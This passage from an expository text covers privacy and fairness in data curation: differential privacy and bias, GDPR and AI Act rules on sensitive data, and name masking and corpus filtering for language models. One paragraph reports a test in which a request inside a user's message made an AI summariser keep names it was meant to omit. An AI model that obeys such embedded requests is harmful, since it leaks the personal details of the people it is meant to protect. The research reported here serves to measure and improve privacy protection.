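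There is less evidence about artificial data generated with noise than about adding noise during training. The effect on a small group depends heavily on how the generator summarises the data and corrects for the noise. A curator should therefore compare each group's size and label rate in the artificial table with the real ones before releasing the table. Because this comparison uses the real data, publishing its results would use some of the privacy budget.

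### Noise in training

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, leaves the records unchanged and adds the noise during training, after capping each record's influence. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found that it reduced neural networks' accuracy far more for underrepresented classes than for others, in tasks that included gender classification and sentiment analysis.

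The survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) says that people often wrongly blame unbalanced data for the unequal effects of noise. Unbalanced data seems an obvious cause because small groups can have too few records to stand out from the noise, but later work that Ghoukasian and Asoodeh cite found unequal effects even with loose privacy guarantees and minimal imbalance. Yao and Juarez (2025) have since sorted the proposed causes and assessed the evidence that each contributes to the disparities or is necessary for them.

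The disparity is also not inevitable. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, measure unfairness as the difference in accuracy between groups. They show that strict privacy makes it hard to achieve both high overall accuracy and high accuracy for minorities, especially when the data contain many rare subgroups. Accepting lower overall accuracy can give good fairness even with strict privacy, but on this measure a model that is equally inaccurate for every group counts as fair.

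SAP's company blog post *differential privacy can improve demographic parity and equalized odds* (2022) reports smaller gaps in decisions between groups on four data sets at $\varepsilon=5$. The models ranked people about as well overall as non-private models did. The improvement appeared only when the engineers chose the model's design and settings specifically for private training, and it disappeared when they trained the best non-private design with DP-SGD. Some of the harm in other experiments may therefore come from using settings that suit ordinary training.

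### The impossibility theorem

Some researchers see the conflict as fundamental. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, describes a three-way trade-off between privacy, usefulness and fairness that limits how far all three can be achieved at once. The theoretical case goes back to Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*. They show that in some cases differential privacy rules out exactly equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, even for an algorithm that knows the whole distribution rather than learning from a sample. They also prove that a private learner can be approximately fair with high probability, and give an efficient algorithm for it.

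Later papers tend to repeat only the negative half of the result, and they word it differently. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) states it for equal opportunity under pure differential privacy, and adds that no classifier satisfying both can be more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer. The survey *Privacy and fairness in machine learning* states it for equalised odds, without mentioning the restriction to pure differential privacy.

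In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal found a gap in the original proof. Cummings and colleagues had altered a table slightly and argued that a classifier that was fair on the old table would be unfair on the new one. Agarwal calculated that both groups still had a true positive rate of 100%, so the classifier remained fair. Agarwal still believed the theorem was correct and proved a stronger one, which covers approximate fairness and several measures of fairness.

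The proof has two steps:

1. Under pure differential privacy, if an algorithm has no chance of producing a certain model from one table, it has no chance of producing it from a neighbouring table, because $e^{\varepsilon}$ times zero is zero. Changing one record after another leads from any table to any other. So a model that is possible for one table is possible for all of them, and an algorithm that must always be fair can only produce models that are fair on every table.
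2. Take any model that treats two people differently, for example by approving a man from X and refusing a woman from Y. Then imagine a table in which almost every woman resembles that woman and would repay, and almost every man resembles that man and would default. The model is grossly unfair on this table. Only a model that gives everyone the same answer is fair on all tables.

The theorem is correct, but its assumptions are strong. It requires $\delta=0$. If $\delta$ is positive, the first step of the proof fails, because the algorithm may occasionally produce a model from one table that it could never produce from the next. Agarwal notes that other researchers have built two algorithms that satisfy this weaker privacy guarantee together with equalised odds. The theorem also requires the algorithm to be fair on every possible table and in every model it might produce, however improbable.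 Agarwal suggests relaxing both fairness requirements.

Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) show in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that equal opportunity can rule out an accurate and fair model even without a privacy requirement. In a lending example, equal opportunity means approving the same share of the women and men who would repay. Scaled up to 800 applicants, the example has 300 women who repay 45% of the time, 100 women who repay 75% of the time, and 400 men who repay 75% or 80% of the time. Approving everyone is the right decision for 65% of applicants. Refusing the 300 women raises this to about 69%, but then only 36% of the women who would repay get a loan, compared with all of the men who would. To equalise these shares while still refusing the 300 women, the bank would have to refuse men who would mostly have repaid, which loses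 more accuracy than refusing the women gained. The most accurate policy that satisfies equal opportunity is therefore to approve everyone.

### Combining noise with a correction

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh write that no comparable impossibility result is known for local privacy. Agarwal's argument carries over in part, because with randomised response any pattern of reported sexes can arise from any pattern of true ones. Suppose the bank trains a model on the reports, and the model approves some applicants and refuses others. The same reports, and so the same model, could have arisen if all the approved applicants were men and all the refused ones women. The bank can therefore never be certain that such a model is fair. But in a table of 1,000 people, reports that misleading are extremely unlikely, and the studies of local noise claim only that gaps usually shrink. Differential privacy can still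 be useful for correcting bias without that certainty.

Noise on the labels can both hide a confidential attribute and correct the bias. Suppose the bank wants to protect the loan decisions with $\varepsilon=\ln 3$. It keeps each man's decision with probability 0.75 and reverses it otherwise. For women, it keeps an approval with probability 0.8 and turns a refusal into an approval with probability 0.4. Men's recorded approval rate stays at 50%, and women's becomes $0.25\times0.8+0.75\times0.4$, which is also 50%. No recorded decision is more than three times as likely under one true decision as under the other, so the guarantee holds. This method makes about 290 in 1,000 labels false, whereas raising the women's rate to 50% without any privacy would take 100 false labels.

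The bank chose 0.8 and 0.4 by looking at the approval rates it is supposed to protect, which complicates any proof of privacy. *FairRR* (2024), which uses randomised response to control a model's disparity in advance, has the same problem because its noise depends on the disparity in the original data. Its results on three standard data sets match or beat those of competing methods. The bank could first estimate the approval rates from noisy counts, but it would give up slightly more privacy and have to accept approximate parity.

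The correction has the same weakness as reweighing. In the table with steady incomes, a model trained on these noisy labels without the sex column still produces a 30-point gap at a cut-off of 0.4.

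## Keeping sensitive data in order to measure and correct bias

Almost every correction in the preceding sections depends on knowing which group each person belongs to. A curator needs the column for sex to give approved women a weight of 1.6, to fill each set with four women and six men, or even to measure the 25-point approval gap. But privacy rules push curators to collect as little as possible, and European law prohibits collecting some protected attributes unless an exception applies.

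The conflict between protecting privacy and correcting bias is milder for sex than for ethnicity, because many organisations record sex anyway. In this section, the 600 men in the loan table therefore stand for a majority ethnic group and the 400 women for a minority ethnic group. Every other number stays the same.

Suppose the bank never asked for anyone's ethnicity. Its records show only that it approved 260 of 560 applicants in postcode X and 140 of 440 in postcode Y. Even if the bank knew from a census exactly how many of its applicants in each postcode belong to the minority, these totals would be consistent with very different approval rates for the two groups. If the officers approved as many minority applicants as the totals allow, the rates were 55% for the minority and 30% for the majority. If they approved as few as possible, the rates were 5% and 63%.

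### Guessing ethnicity from name and address

Auditors who lack the column often estimate it, usually by the surname-and-address method that Wang describes. Suppose 30% of the people with a certain surname belong to the minority, and 80% of the minority and 20% of the majority live in Y. The chance that someone in Y with that surname belongs to the minority is then (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 63%. For someone with the same surname in X, it is 10%. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group.

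The auditor then has to turn these chances into an approval gap. The table compares three of the ways to do this, using postcode alone. In the left column, the officers judged by ethnicity, as in the loan table. In the right column, they looked only at the postcode and approved 50% of applicants in X and 20% in Y.

| | Officers judged by ethnicity | Officers judged by postcode |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 25 points | 18 points |
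| Put everyone in the likelier group | 15 points | 30 points |
| Count everyone as part majority, part minority | 9 points | 18 points |
| Correct for wrong guesses, assuming postcode had no effect on approval | 25 points | 51 points |

Each way of counting gives a wrong answer in at least one column, and the auditor cannot tell which column applies from postcodes and decisions alone. Adding surnames reduces the errors but does not solve the problem, because people whose names and neighbourhoods are typical of their group may be treated differently from the rest of the group.

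In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) tested such estimates of race on US mortgage applications for which race was known. Assigning people to their most likely group generally exaggerated the gap between groups, and the size of the error depended heavily on how sure the auditor had to be before assigning anyone. Counting each person partly in each group, in proportion to the estimated probabilities, tended to understate the gap. The lending study by Coots and colleagues also relied on estimates of race and gender, so the differences in profit it found between groups may contain similar errors.

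Guesses are even less suitable for correcting individual decisions. If the bank gave everyone in Y a bonus to make up for past bias, 120 majority applicants would receive it and 80 minority applicants in X would not.

Guessing people's sensitive traits instead of asking for them may not avoid the privacy rules. In a 2022 case about an official's declaration that named a spouse or partner, the EU's Court of Justice held that data can fall under the strictest rules if they reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. Guessing from photographs raises a further problem, because the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their race. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data sets, so a bias test might still be allowed.

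### Asking for volunteers

The bank could instead ask applicants for their ethnicity and make the answer optional. But the people who answer may differ from those who don't, especially if the bank asks after announcing its decisions.

Suppose half of all applicants reply, except that only a fifth of refused minority applicants do. The bank receives replies from 300 majority applicants, 150 of whom the officers approved, and 110 minority applicants, 50 of whom they approved. The measured gap in approval rates is about 5 points (50% minus 45%), when the true gap is 25. The bank can see that refused applicants replied less often, but weighting the replies to compensate still gives a gap of only 4 points, because the bank cannot see that most of the refused applicants who didn't reply are from the minority group.

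Asking everyone at the time of application avoids this distortion, but some people will suspect that the answer affects their chances. Randomising the answers may reassure them, and an auditor can still recover the group totals. Consent is also legally weak if people feel they have to say yes to get a loan.

### Leaving the data with someone else

A third party, such as a regulator or a statistical office, could hold the ethnicity column and tell the bank only the size of the gap. Multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods, can measure the gap without any single organisation holding the column.

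In one simple version, 1 stands for the minority and 0 for the majority. A minority applicant picks a random number below 10,000, say 7,312, and sends it to the regulator. The bank receives 2,689, because the two numbers add up to 10,001, which leaves 1 after subtracting 10,000. Each number alone is random and reveals nothing. To count the minority applicants among the 400 approved ones, the bank tells the regulator which rows it approved. Each side adds up its own numbers for those rows, and they add the two totals together. They then subtract 10,000 as many times as they can, which leaves the number of minority applicants approved, in this case 100.

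*The unfair side of Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (Calvi, Malgieri and Kotzinos, 2024) reports that such methods could let organisations certify a model as fair, train a fair model, and check that the certified model is the one in use, without revealing anyone's protected attributes. Developers have already built a system based on the technique to detect VAT fraud for the Estonian tax authority.

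Exact totals can still reveal an individual's ethnicity. If the bank asks how many approved applicants belong to a minority, and then asks again with one applicant left out, the difference between the answers shows whether that applicant belongs to it. The regulator therefore has to refuse some questions or add noise to its answers. The scheme also fails if the two sides pool their numbers, or if applicants do not trust either of them enough to answer truthfully.

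Correcting bias this way is harder than measuring it. Suppose the regulator computed the reweighing weights and sent them to the bank. Among approved applicants, minority applicants would have a weight of 1.6 and majority applicants 0.8. The bank knows whom it approved, so it could infer each person's ethnicity from the weight. To prevent this, the parties would also have to train the model jointly, and the bank would need another way to find out what went wrong if the result was poor.

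### Using the attribute in training but not in decisions

The bank could hold ethnicity for past applicants, use it to correct the model, and never ask new applicants about it. Reweighing works like this, as do the transformations by Gambs and Sharma. The bank can keep the ethnicity data in a separate file that loan officers do not see, and ethnicity is not formally used in any decision.

But a model that is not given a person's group can favour that group only through other columns. In the version of the table with steady incomes, approving everyone who has one means approving 60% of the majority and 30% of the minority. If the bank trains a model to close this gap, the model must either ignore income or favour postcode Y. For example, it could also approve 170 of the 272 people in Y who have no steady income, chosen at random. About 140 of them would belong to the minority and 30 to the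 majority, so both groups' approval rates would be about 65%.

The correction does not help the 56 minority applicants in X who lack a steady income, and it benefits 30 majority applicants because of where they live. If the model had access to ethnicity data, 120 extra loans to minority applicants in either postcode would have been enough, but the bank would then be openly deciding by ethnicity.

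Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied training that uses group membership to reduce disparities but withholds it from the finished model. They proved that, in general, when other features partly reveal the group, such training makes the model treat members of the same group differently because of irrelevant features. For the same parity, it also usually sacrifices more accuracy than setting a separate pass mark for each group.

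This kind of correction also conflicts with hiding the protected attribute from outsiders, because it works through proxies, which a curator removes to stop people from guessing ethnicity. In the earlier example of a lender whose female applicants repay more often than men with identical finances, nothing in the other columns distinguishes the two groups, so training with the sex column would not help a model that has to decide without it.

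### How many records are enough

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the principle of data minimisation, which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. *SoK: Data Minimization in Machine Learning*, by Staab, Jovanović, Mai and colleagues, distinguishes removing records from reducing the information in each record, for example by dropping a column or making its values less precise. California's privacy law contains a similar principle, and the paper reports that European regulators have imposed large fines for breaches of data minimisation.

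When a bank measures bias, the requirement that data be "adequate" matters as much as the requirement that it be "limited". Suppose approval rates are around 40% and the bank wants the gap between two groups to be at least twice its standard error. The bank then needs about 30 people from each group if the gap is 25 points, and about 770 if it is 5 points. Because the bank does not know the size of the gap in advance, it cannot determine how much data is necessary until it has collected some.

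The makeup of the sample also matters, because measuring a gap accurately can expose a larger share of the minority. Suppose a larger table has 10,000 applicants, 500 of them from the minority, with the same approval rates of 50% and 25%. A random sample of 200 would include about 10 minority applicants, and the measured gap would have a standard error of 14 points. Sampling 100 people from each group would reduce the standard error to 7 points. The bank would still collect 200 records, but it would know the ethnicity of 20% of the minority and only 1% of the majority.

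Shrinking the training data also affects groups unequally. If the bank kept a random quarter of the original loan table, the standard error of the majority's approval rate in X would rise from 2.3 to 4.6 points, and the minority's from 4.8 to 9.7. An overall accuracy figure would hardly reflect the minority's increase, because the minority makes up only 14% of the people in X.

Experiments on this are scarce. In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) reduced the data available to recommender systems. Average performance did not necessarily fall much, but it fell more for some users than for others. This supports the arithmetic, although they compared users, not ethnic groups, and recommending films is a different task from granting loans. Staab and colleagues note that careful minimisation can even improve a model,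 for instance by removing irrelevant data, but they mention fairness only as a goal loosely connected to minimisation.

Staab and colleagues point out that removing records lowers the risk for the population as a whole but does not protect the people whose records remain. By the $1/n_g$ rule, each of the 20 remaining minority applicants in X would affect the model four times as much as each of the original 80, which makes membership inference easier.

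The number of columns is a poor measure of privacy because one column can reveal another. Even without the ethnicity column, an outsider can guess each person's ethnic group from their postcode with 80% accuracy. If the bank wants to measure bias, it makes more sense to limit who can see the ethnicity column and how long it is kept than to remove records from a minority group that is already small.

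### Privacy technologies that hide bias

Calvi and colleagues examine the same conflict in privacy-enhancing technologies, which include anonymisation, artificial data, differential privacy and computation on encrypted data. They argue that these technologies, which policymakers treat as safeguards, can also cause harm. Their study reviews law and earlier research and includes no new experiments.

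Calvi and colleagues point out that anonymising data can prevent the next organisation that uses it from checking for bias. Suppose a hospital removes ethnicity from its records to make them anonymous and gives them to a software company, which trains a model on them. If the system counts as high-risk, the AI Act requires the company to examine its data for bias, but the company no longer has the information it needs. The hospital has that information but did not build the model. It could share pseudonymised records that include ethnicity, but these would still be personal data. Calvi and colleagues want curators to tell the next organisation what they removed or changed, and think the EU's current transparency rules are insufficient for this.

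Coarser categories can hide bias as well. A wide age band may conceal a problem that affects only some of the ages in it, and a column that allows only "male" or "female" makes it impossible to measure how a model treats anyone else. Calvi and colleagues acknowledge that anonymised data are not always more biased, and cite work in which the differences were small. But Arcolezi and colleagues found much larger gaps, so small differences can't be assumed.

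In federated learning, several organisations train one model together without sharing records. Each trains on its own data and shares only the resulting model updates. Calvi and colleagues describe research in which a few participants with biased data passed their bias to the shared model, and through it to the other participants, who cannot inspect those records to find the cause. Encrypted computation leaves the data intact, so testing for bias remains possible in principle, but one version introduced new bias when researchers combined it with federated training.

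With artificial data, companies can balance a data set without collecting extra photos or records from small groups. But someone still has to collect real data to generate the artificial records, which can reproduce the original bias.

Large technology companies can afford these methods more easily than their competitors, and if the resulting data count as anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to those data. The companies with the most power over people could then escape the rules most easily. This is a prediction based on how the law defines personal data, not a finding.

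A company can hide sensitive information from the people making decisions while others use it to measure bias. Calvi and colleagues give the example of Airbnb, which stopped showing hosts a guest's profile photo before booking. The change slightly helped guests whom hosts perceive as Black. Airbnb could detect this improvement only because it had data on perceived race that hosts did not use in their decisions.

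They recommend that organisations examine such trade-offs in a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR already requires for high-risk processing. But the requirement applies only to personal data, and only to the organisation that decides how to use them. Consulting the people affected is good practice but not an obligation.

### GDPR Article 9 and the first exception

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories cover a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data used to identify someone and all genetic data. Sex and age are not on the list, so the bank can keep a column for sex under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but it needs an exception to keep one for ethnicity.

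Explicit consent is one exception, and it covers volunteers. Another applies when a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 gives this permission. It supports a duty, also in Article 10, that requires providers, the organisations that develop AI systems, to examine their training and test data for bias and take measures to correct it (Van Bekkum, 2024, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*). Recital 70 of the Act links the permission to the public-interest exception in the GDPR.

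Article 10(5) covered only providers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring systems. A bank could have used it for a scoring model it built but not for one it bought, because the Act classes the buyer as a deployer. Developers of systems outside the high-risk list could not have used it either. Article 10(5) never took effect, because the EU replaced it with Article 4a a few days before it was due to apply.

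### What Article 4a allows

Article 4a belongs to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. According to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the Commission proposed the package on 19 November 2025, negotiators agreed on it on 7 May 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) gives the final vote as 423 for, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

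The law firm Osborne Clarke has published the full text with the changes marked in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Paragraph 1 allows providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data, exceptionally and only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Paragraph 2 extends this to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. For them, the bias must be likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The paragraph emphasises systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, which include the bank's scoring model if its refusals become labels for the next model.

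Everyone who uses Article 4a must meet all six conditions, in addition to the rest of the GDPR.

| Condition | What it means for the bank |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | It must consider the alternatives before it collects ethnicity |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | It keeps ethnicity under codes, and the marketing department cannot use it |
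| (c) Safeguards against misuse, with strict, documented access for authorised people who have a duty of confidentiality | It logs who opens the file |
| (d) No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | It cannot pass the column to an outside company |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The column has an end date |
| (f) Records that explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do | It writes down its reasons |

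Condition (a) should be easier to meet than it looks, because ethnicity guessed from postcodes can be far off, and artificial data with an ethnicity column have to be generated from real data that contain one. But if another organisation already holds good artificial data on similar applicants, the bank may have to use those first.

Condition (d) restricts some of the ways to avoid the conflict. Read literally, it prevents a bank from passing ethnicity to an independent auditor or to the company that supplied its model. The supplier may need those records because it cannot otherwise see how its model performs on the bank's applicants. Allowing deployers to run their own tests solves part of this problem, since the bank can measure the gap and report only the result. It is less clear whether the random numbers in a multi-party computation count as a transfer. The condition does not apply when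 applicants send their ethnicity directly to a regulator, but the regulator then needs its own legal permission to hold it.

Condition (e) suits a one-time correction better than continuous monitoring. A model that is fair this year may treat new applicants unfairly next year, and by then the bank may have deleted the data it needs to check. It would have to collect ethnicity data again, unless it had justified a longer retention period from the start.

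Article 4a also does not give anyone a right to obtain data. The software company in the hospital example may now process ethnicity, but this permission does not help if the hospital has already removed the column.

### Objections and changes to the proposal

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. On 20 January 2026, it and the EDPB responded to the Commission's draft in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*. They supported the extension in principle, reasoning that undetected bias may harm more people than the test data put at risk and that no list of high-risk systems can include every harmful one. But they wanted a narrower exception to prevent abuse. The table compares the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) with their requests and the final law.

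| | Commission's proposal | What the authorities wanted | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Necessary" for providers of high-risk systems, "necessary and proportionate" for others | Strict necessity for everyone | Strict necessity for everyone |
| Bias outside the high-risk rules | A reference to the purposes of paragraph 1 | Only sufficiently serious risks, limited to the harms named in Article 10 | The harms named in Article 10 |
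| Examples | None | Specific examples in a recital | Scoring tools for public permits and licences |
| Duty to test | Unclear, because paragraph 1 "may apply" to others | A clear statement either way | No duty for those covered by paragraph 2 |

The lawmakers' reasons, given in recital 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), were that bias can also arise from how a deployer uses a system and that systems outside the high-risk list can discriminate too. A biased tool for assessing permit applications, for example, can in effect shut some groups out of a public service. The lawmakers also wanted the permission to apply early, so that providers could start looking for bias before the high-risk duties take effect.

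The authorities got most of what they asked for, except that the final text does not require the risk to be serious. It lists the kinds of harm, but even a small risk of discrimination seems to qualify, which leaves strict necessity as the main limit. They also stressed that data protection authorities should be the main supervisors of this processing, so how much the bank may collect will depend largely on how those authorities interpret "strictly".

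Because paragraph 2 creates no duty, a company outside the high-risk rules can still avoid learning about its bias by not collecting the data. It also avoids the documentation, security measures and deletion plan that Article 4a requires for testing. The law has removed a legal obstacle for companies that want to measure bias, but it gives reluctant companies little reason to start.

### The pending GDPR amendments

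The separate Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, is not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced the same day. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin once the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027.

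The Commission had wanted to remove pseudonymised data from the scope of the GDPR in some cases. The member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add new rules on pseudonymisation, supported by guidance from the EDPB. They would also let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of a "legitimate interest", with a right for people to object.

Legitimate interest alone would not let the bank collect ethnicity. It is a ground under Article 6, which applies to all personal data, and special categories such as ethnicity also need an exception under Article 9. Unless the final amendments add a suitable exception, Article 4a will remain the main route for testing AI systems for ethnic bias without consent.

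### The United States and the United Kingdom

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgage lenders are the main exception, because federal law requires them to collect and report race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can look for discrimination. An auditor can therefore measure racial disparities directly for mortgages, but usually has to guess people's race for car loans and credit cards. The United Kingdom still has its own version of Article 9, but its Data Protection Act 2018 includes an exception for monitoring equality. An organisation may process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation to check whether groups receive equal treatment, as long as it does not use the data for decisions about particular individuals. People can tell the organisation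 in writing to stop using their data this way. The exception is not limited to AI, so a bank could use it to check its loan officers' decisions before it had a model.

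## Filtering and masking text for language models

A language model learns to predict the next word by training on large amounts of text, such as web pages, messages or clinical notes. Unlike a table, text has no columns, so a curator cannot delete names or ethnicity in one step. A name can appear anywhere in a sentence, and a writer's dialect, which can hint at ethnicity, can show throughout the text.

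Curators prepare text for language models by masking, filtering and deduplicating it. Masking finds and replaces names, addresses and numbers, and deduplication removes repeated passages. Both mainly protect privacy. Filtering uses a word list or a classifier to drop whole pages, mainly to keep out hateful, sexual or low-quality text. Any of these methods can work worse for some groups than for others.

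### Masking and the names it misses

Phone numbers and email addresses follow fixed patterns, so simple rules find most of them. Names do not follow fixed patterns, so most masking tools use named entity recognition, in which a model uses each word and its context to label it as part of a person's name, a place, an organisation or something else.

Removing names from text, as from tables, also removes a proxy for ethnicity. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports that language models inferred the race of voters in Florida and North Carolina with up to 84.7% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the standard surname-and-address method.

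Text can reveal a person's race even after their name is removed. In race-blind charging, prosecutors first read a police report without the suspect's name or race. According to *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, the first version of bc2, a redaction tool for this purpose, missed race-related details in 30% of cases. It sometimes overlooked abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman, or passages in a foreign language. The developers changed its instructions so that it masks the abbreviations and replaces foreign text with an English translation.

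Masking tools can also miss some groups' names more often than others. Suppose the bank wants to train a model on its letters to the 1,000 applicants, 600 from the majority ethnic group and 400 from the minority. Its masking tool misses 5% of the majority's names and 15% of the minority's. The tool finds 91% of all names, but 60 of the 90 people whose names remain belong to the minority.

Tests of commercial tools have found larger gaps. Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022), in *Behind the Mask*, put first names into 32 messages from customer-service chats and ran three masking tools on them. They assigned a name to an ethnic group if more than 75% of people with that name belonged to it. The table shows the percentage of names each tool missed.

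| Names | Amazon | Google | Microsoft Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Pacific Islander (mortgage records) | 38.2% | 51.2% | 29.2% |
| White (mortgage records) | 25.3% | 18.6% | 25.8% |
| Black women (New York births) | 30.1% | 62.8% | 34.7% |
| White men (New York births) | 28.2% | 25.2% | 27.4% |

The names in the first two rows are about equally common in the United States, so rarity does not explain the difference between those rows. Presidio's gap between them was not statistically significant, and Google's was the only significant gap between the last two rows. The pattern also varied by data set. In another comparison of equally common names, Amazon's tool missed 20% of Black names and 28% of Hispanic names.

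Some names are harder to detect because they have other meanings. The tools missed 42% of these names, such as "Young" or "Egypt", and 24% of the rest. Short names such as "My" and "Do" were also difficult. Neither factor fully explains the racial gap, because the tools missed Asian names more often than White names of nearly every length. Full names gave the tools more information, and the average miss rate for members of the US Congress was only 7% to 13%.

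Hospital notes are longer and give more context, but tools miss some groups' names more often there too. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) tested nine tools on 100 templates based on hospital discharge records, filled with names from 16 sets that differed by gender, race, popularity and decade. Recall (the share of names found) ranged from 63% to 97%. On average, the tools recognised rare names associated with White people better than more common names associated with Asian people.

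A tool can protect every group about equally and still protect them all poorly. Philter, which uses fixed rules, had almost the same recall for every racial group but missed a fifth of all names. Only 23% of the words it masked as names were names, so it also damaged the notes by masking many other words.

Xiao and colleagues reduced the gaps by training two of the tools further. One, NeuroNER, at first had a recall of 95.3%, and the recall for each racial group differed from the average by 4.4 percentage points. After more training on clinical notes with names from all 16 sets, recall rose to 97.8% and the difference fell to 1.9 points. The same training with only the most popular names lowered recall to 86.5% and raised the difference to 6.5 points. A curator who wants equal protection therefore needs a varied list of names and some knowledge of which groups use them.

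### Masking with newer tools

Newer tools still miss many names. In tests on police reports by bc2's developers, Presidio missed at least one name in 71.3% of cases and OpenAI's Privacy Filter in 66.6%. GABRIEL, another OpenAI tool, missed at least one in 22.8% of cases when run with GPT-5.4. This measure is strict, since a tool that finds 95% of names would miss at least one in 64% of cases with 20 names each. But one missed name can be enough to identify a suspect or a witness.

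For *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. "Albanir", for example, is a Brazilian name that resembles "Albania". GPT-5 recognised 97% of popular American first names but only 72% of the collected names, and it recognised 12% of those resembling minerals.

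The test sentences were deliberately ambiguous, and volunteers recognised only about two thirds of a selection of names that the models often got wrong. Newer models generally found more names than older ones. Pham and colleagues did not sort the names by ethnicity, but they argue that people whose names fall outside the dominant linguistic patterns get less privacy.

The text can also interfere with masking. Pham and colleagues tested Clio, a system that Anthropic uses to summarise conversations with its Claude models while leaving out personal details. When a user's message included a request to keep a certain name intact, the share of summaries containing an ambiguous name rose from 3.9% to 18.2%.

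A curator can limit the damage from missed names by replacing the detected ones with invented names instead of a marker such as "NAME". An outsider who sees markers knows that any remaining name is real, but real names are harder to spot among invented ones. If the bank used only common majority names, though, the 60 minority names that its tool missed would still stand out. The model would also learn from letters in which the other 340 minority customers appear to belong to the majority.

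### Word lists and minority text

Google built C4, a corpus of English web pages, to train a language model. The developers dropped every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocompletion.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined the pages that the list removed. Using a classifier to estimate the variety of English on each page, they found that the list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Only 31% of the removed pages they sampled were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

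The list was most likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations. In a small sample, most of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" were offensive or sexual, which fitted the purpose of the list. But 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither, and some of these harmless pages were about same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists on web text.

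C4 would contain very little African American English even without the list. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) puts its share of pages at 0.11% before the list was applied and 0.07% after. The choice of sources and the earlier processing affect that share more than the list does.

Both studies used a classifier trained on tweets, which makes many mistakes on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked speakers of African American English to check some of the C4 texts. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the classifier rated 50–60% likely to be in it, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names. The true share of the dialect may therefore be even smaller, and the 42% includes pages that are not in the dialect.

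### Quality filters

Many newer corpora are filtered with classifiers instead of word lists. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream White English.

A quality filter often learns to distinguish a reference collection of good text, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages. It can use any feature that separates them, even one unrelated to quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a filter that gave higher scores to short texts because the texts in its reference collection were shorter. A page written in a dialect that is rare in the reference collection can score lower for the same reason. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that filters trained on Wikipedia and a similar collection favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.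 But two of the three filters that did not disadvantage African American English in the test by Deas and colleagues also used Wikipedia as a reference, so the reference alone does not determine the result.

Small differences in the share of each group's text that filters keep add up when a curator applies several filters in turn. Suppose 40 of 1,000 pages are in a minority dialect, and each of three filters keeps 80% of the majority's pages and 60% of the minority's. About 492 majority pages and 9 minority pages remain, so the minority's share falls from 4% to 1.7%.

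Replacing a toxicity filter may not improve how a language model handles queer slang if a quality filter is causing the problem. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, compared a language model's performance on each slang term with the scores that the filters of Dolma, an open corpus, gave to examples of the term. Performance was significantly related to the quality scores but not to the toxicity scores.

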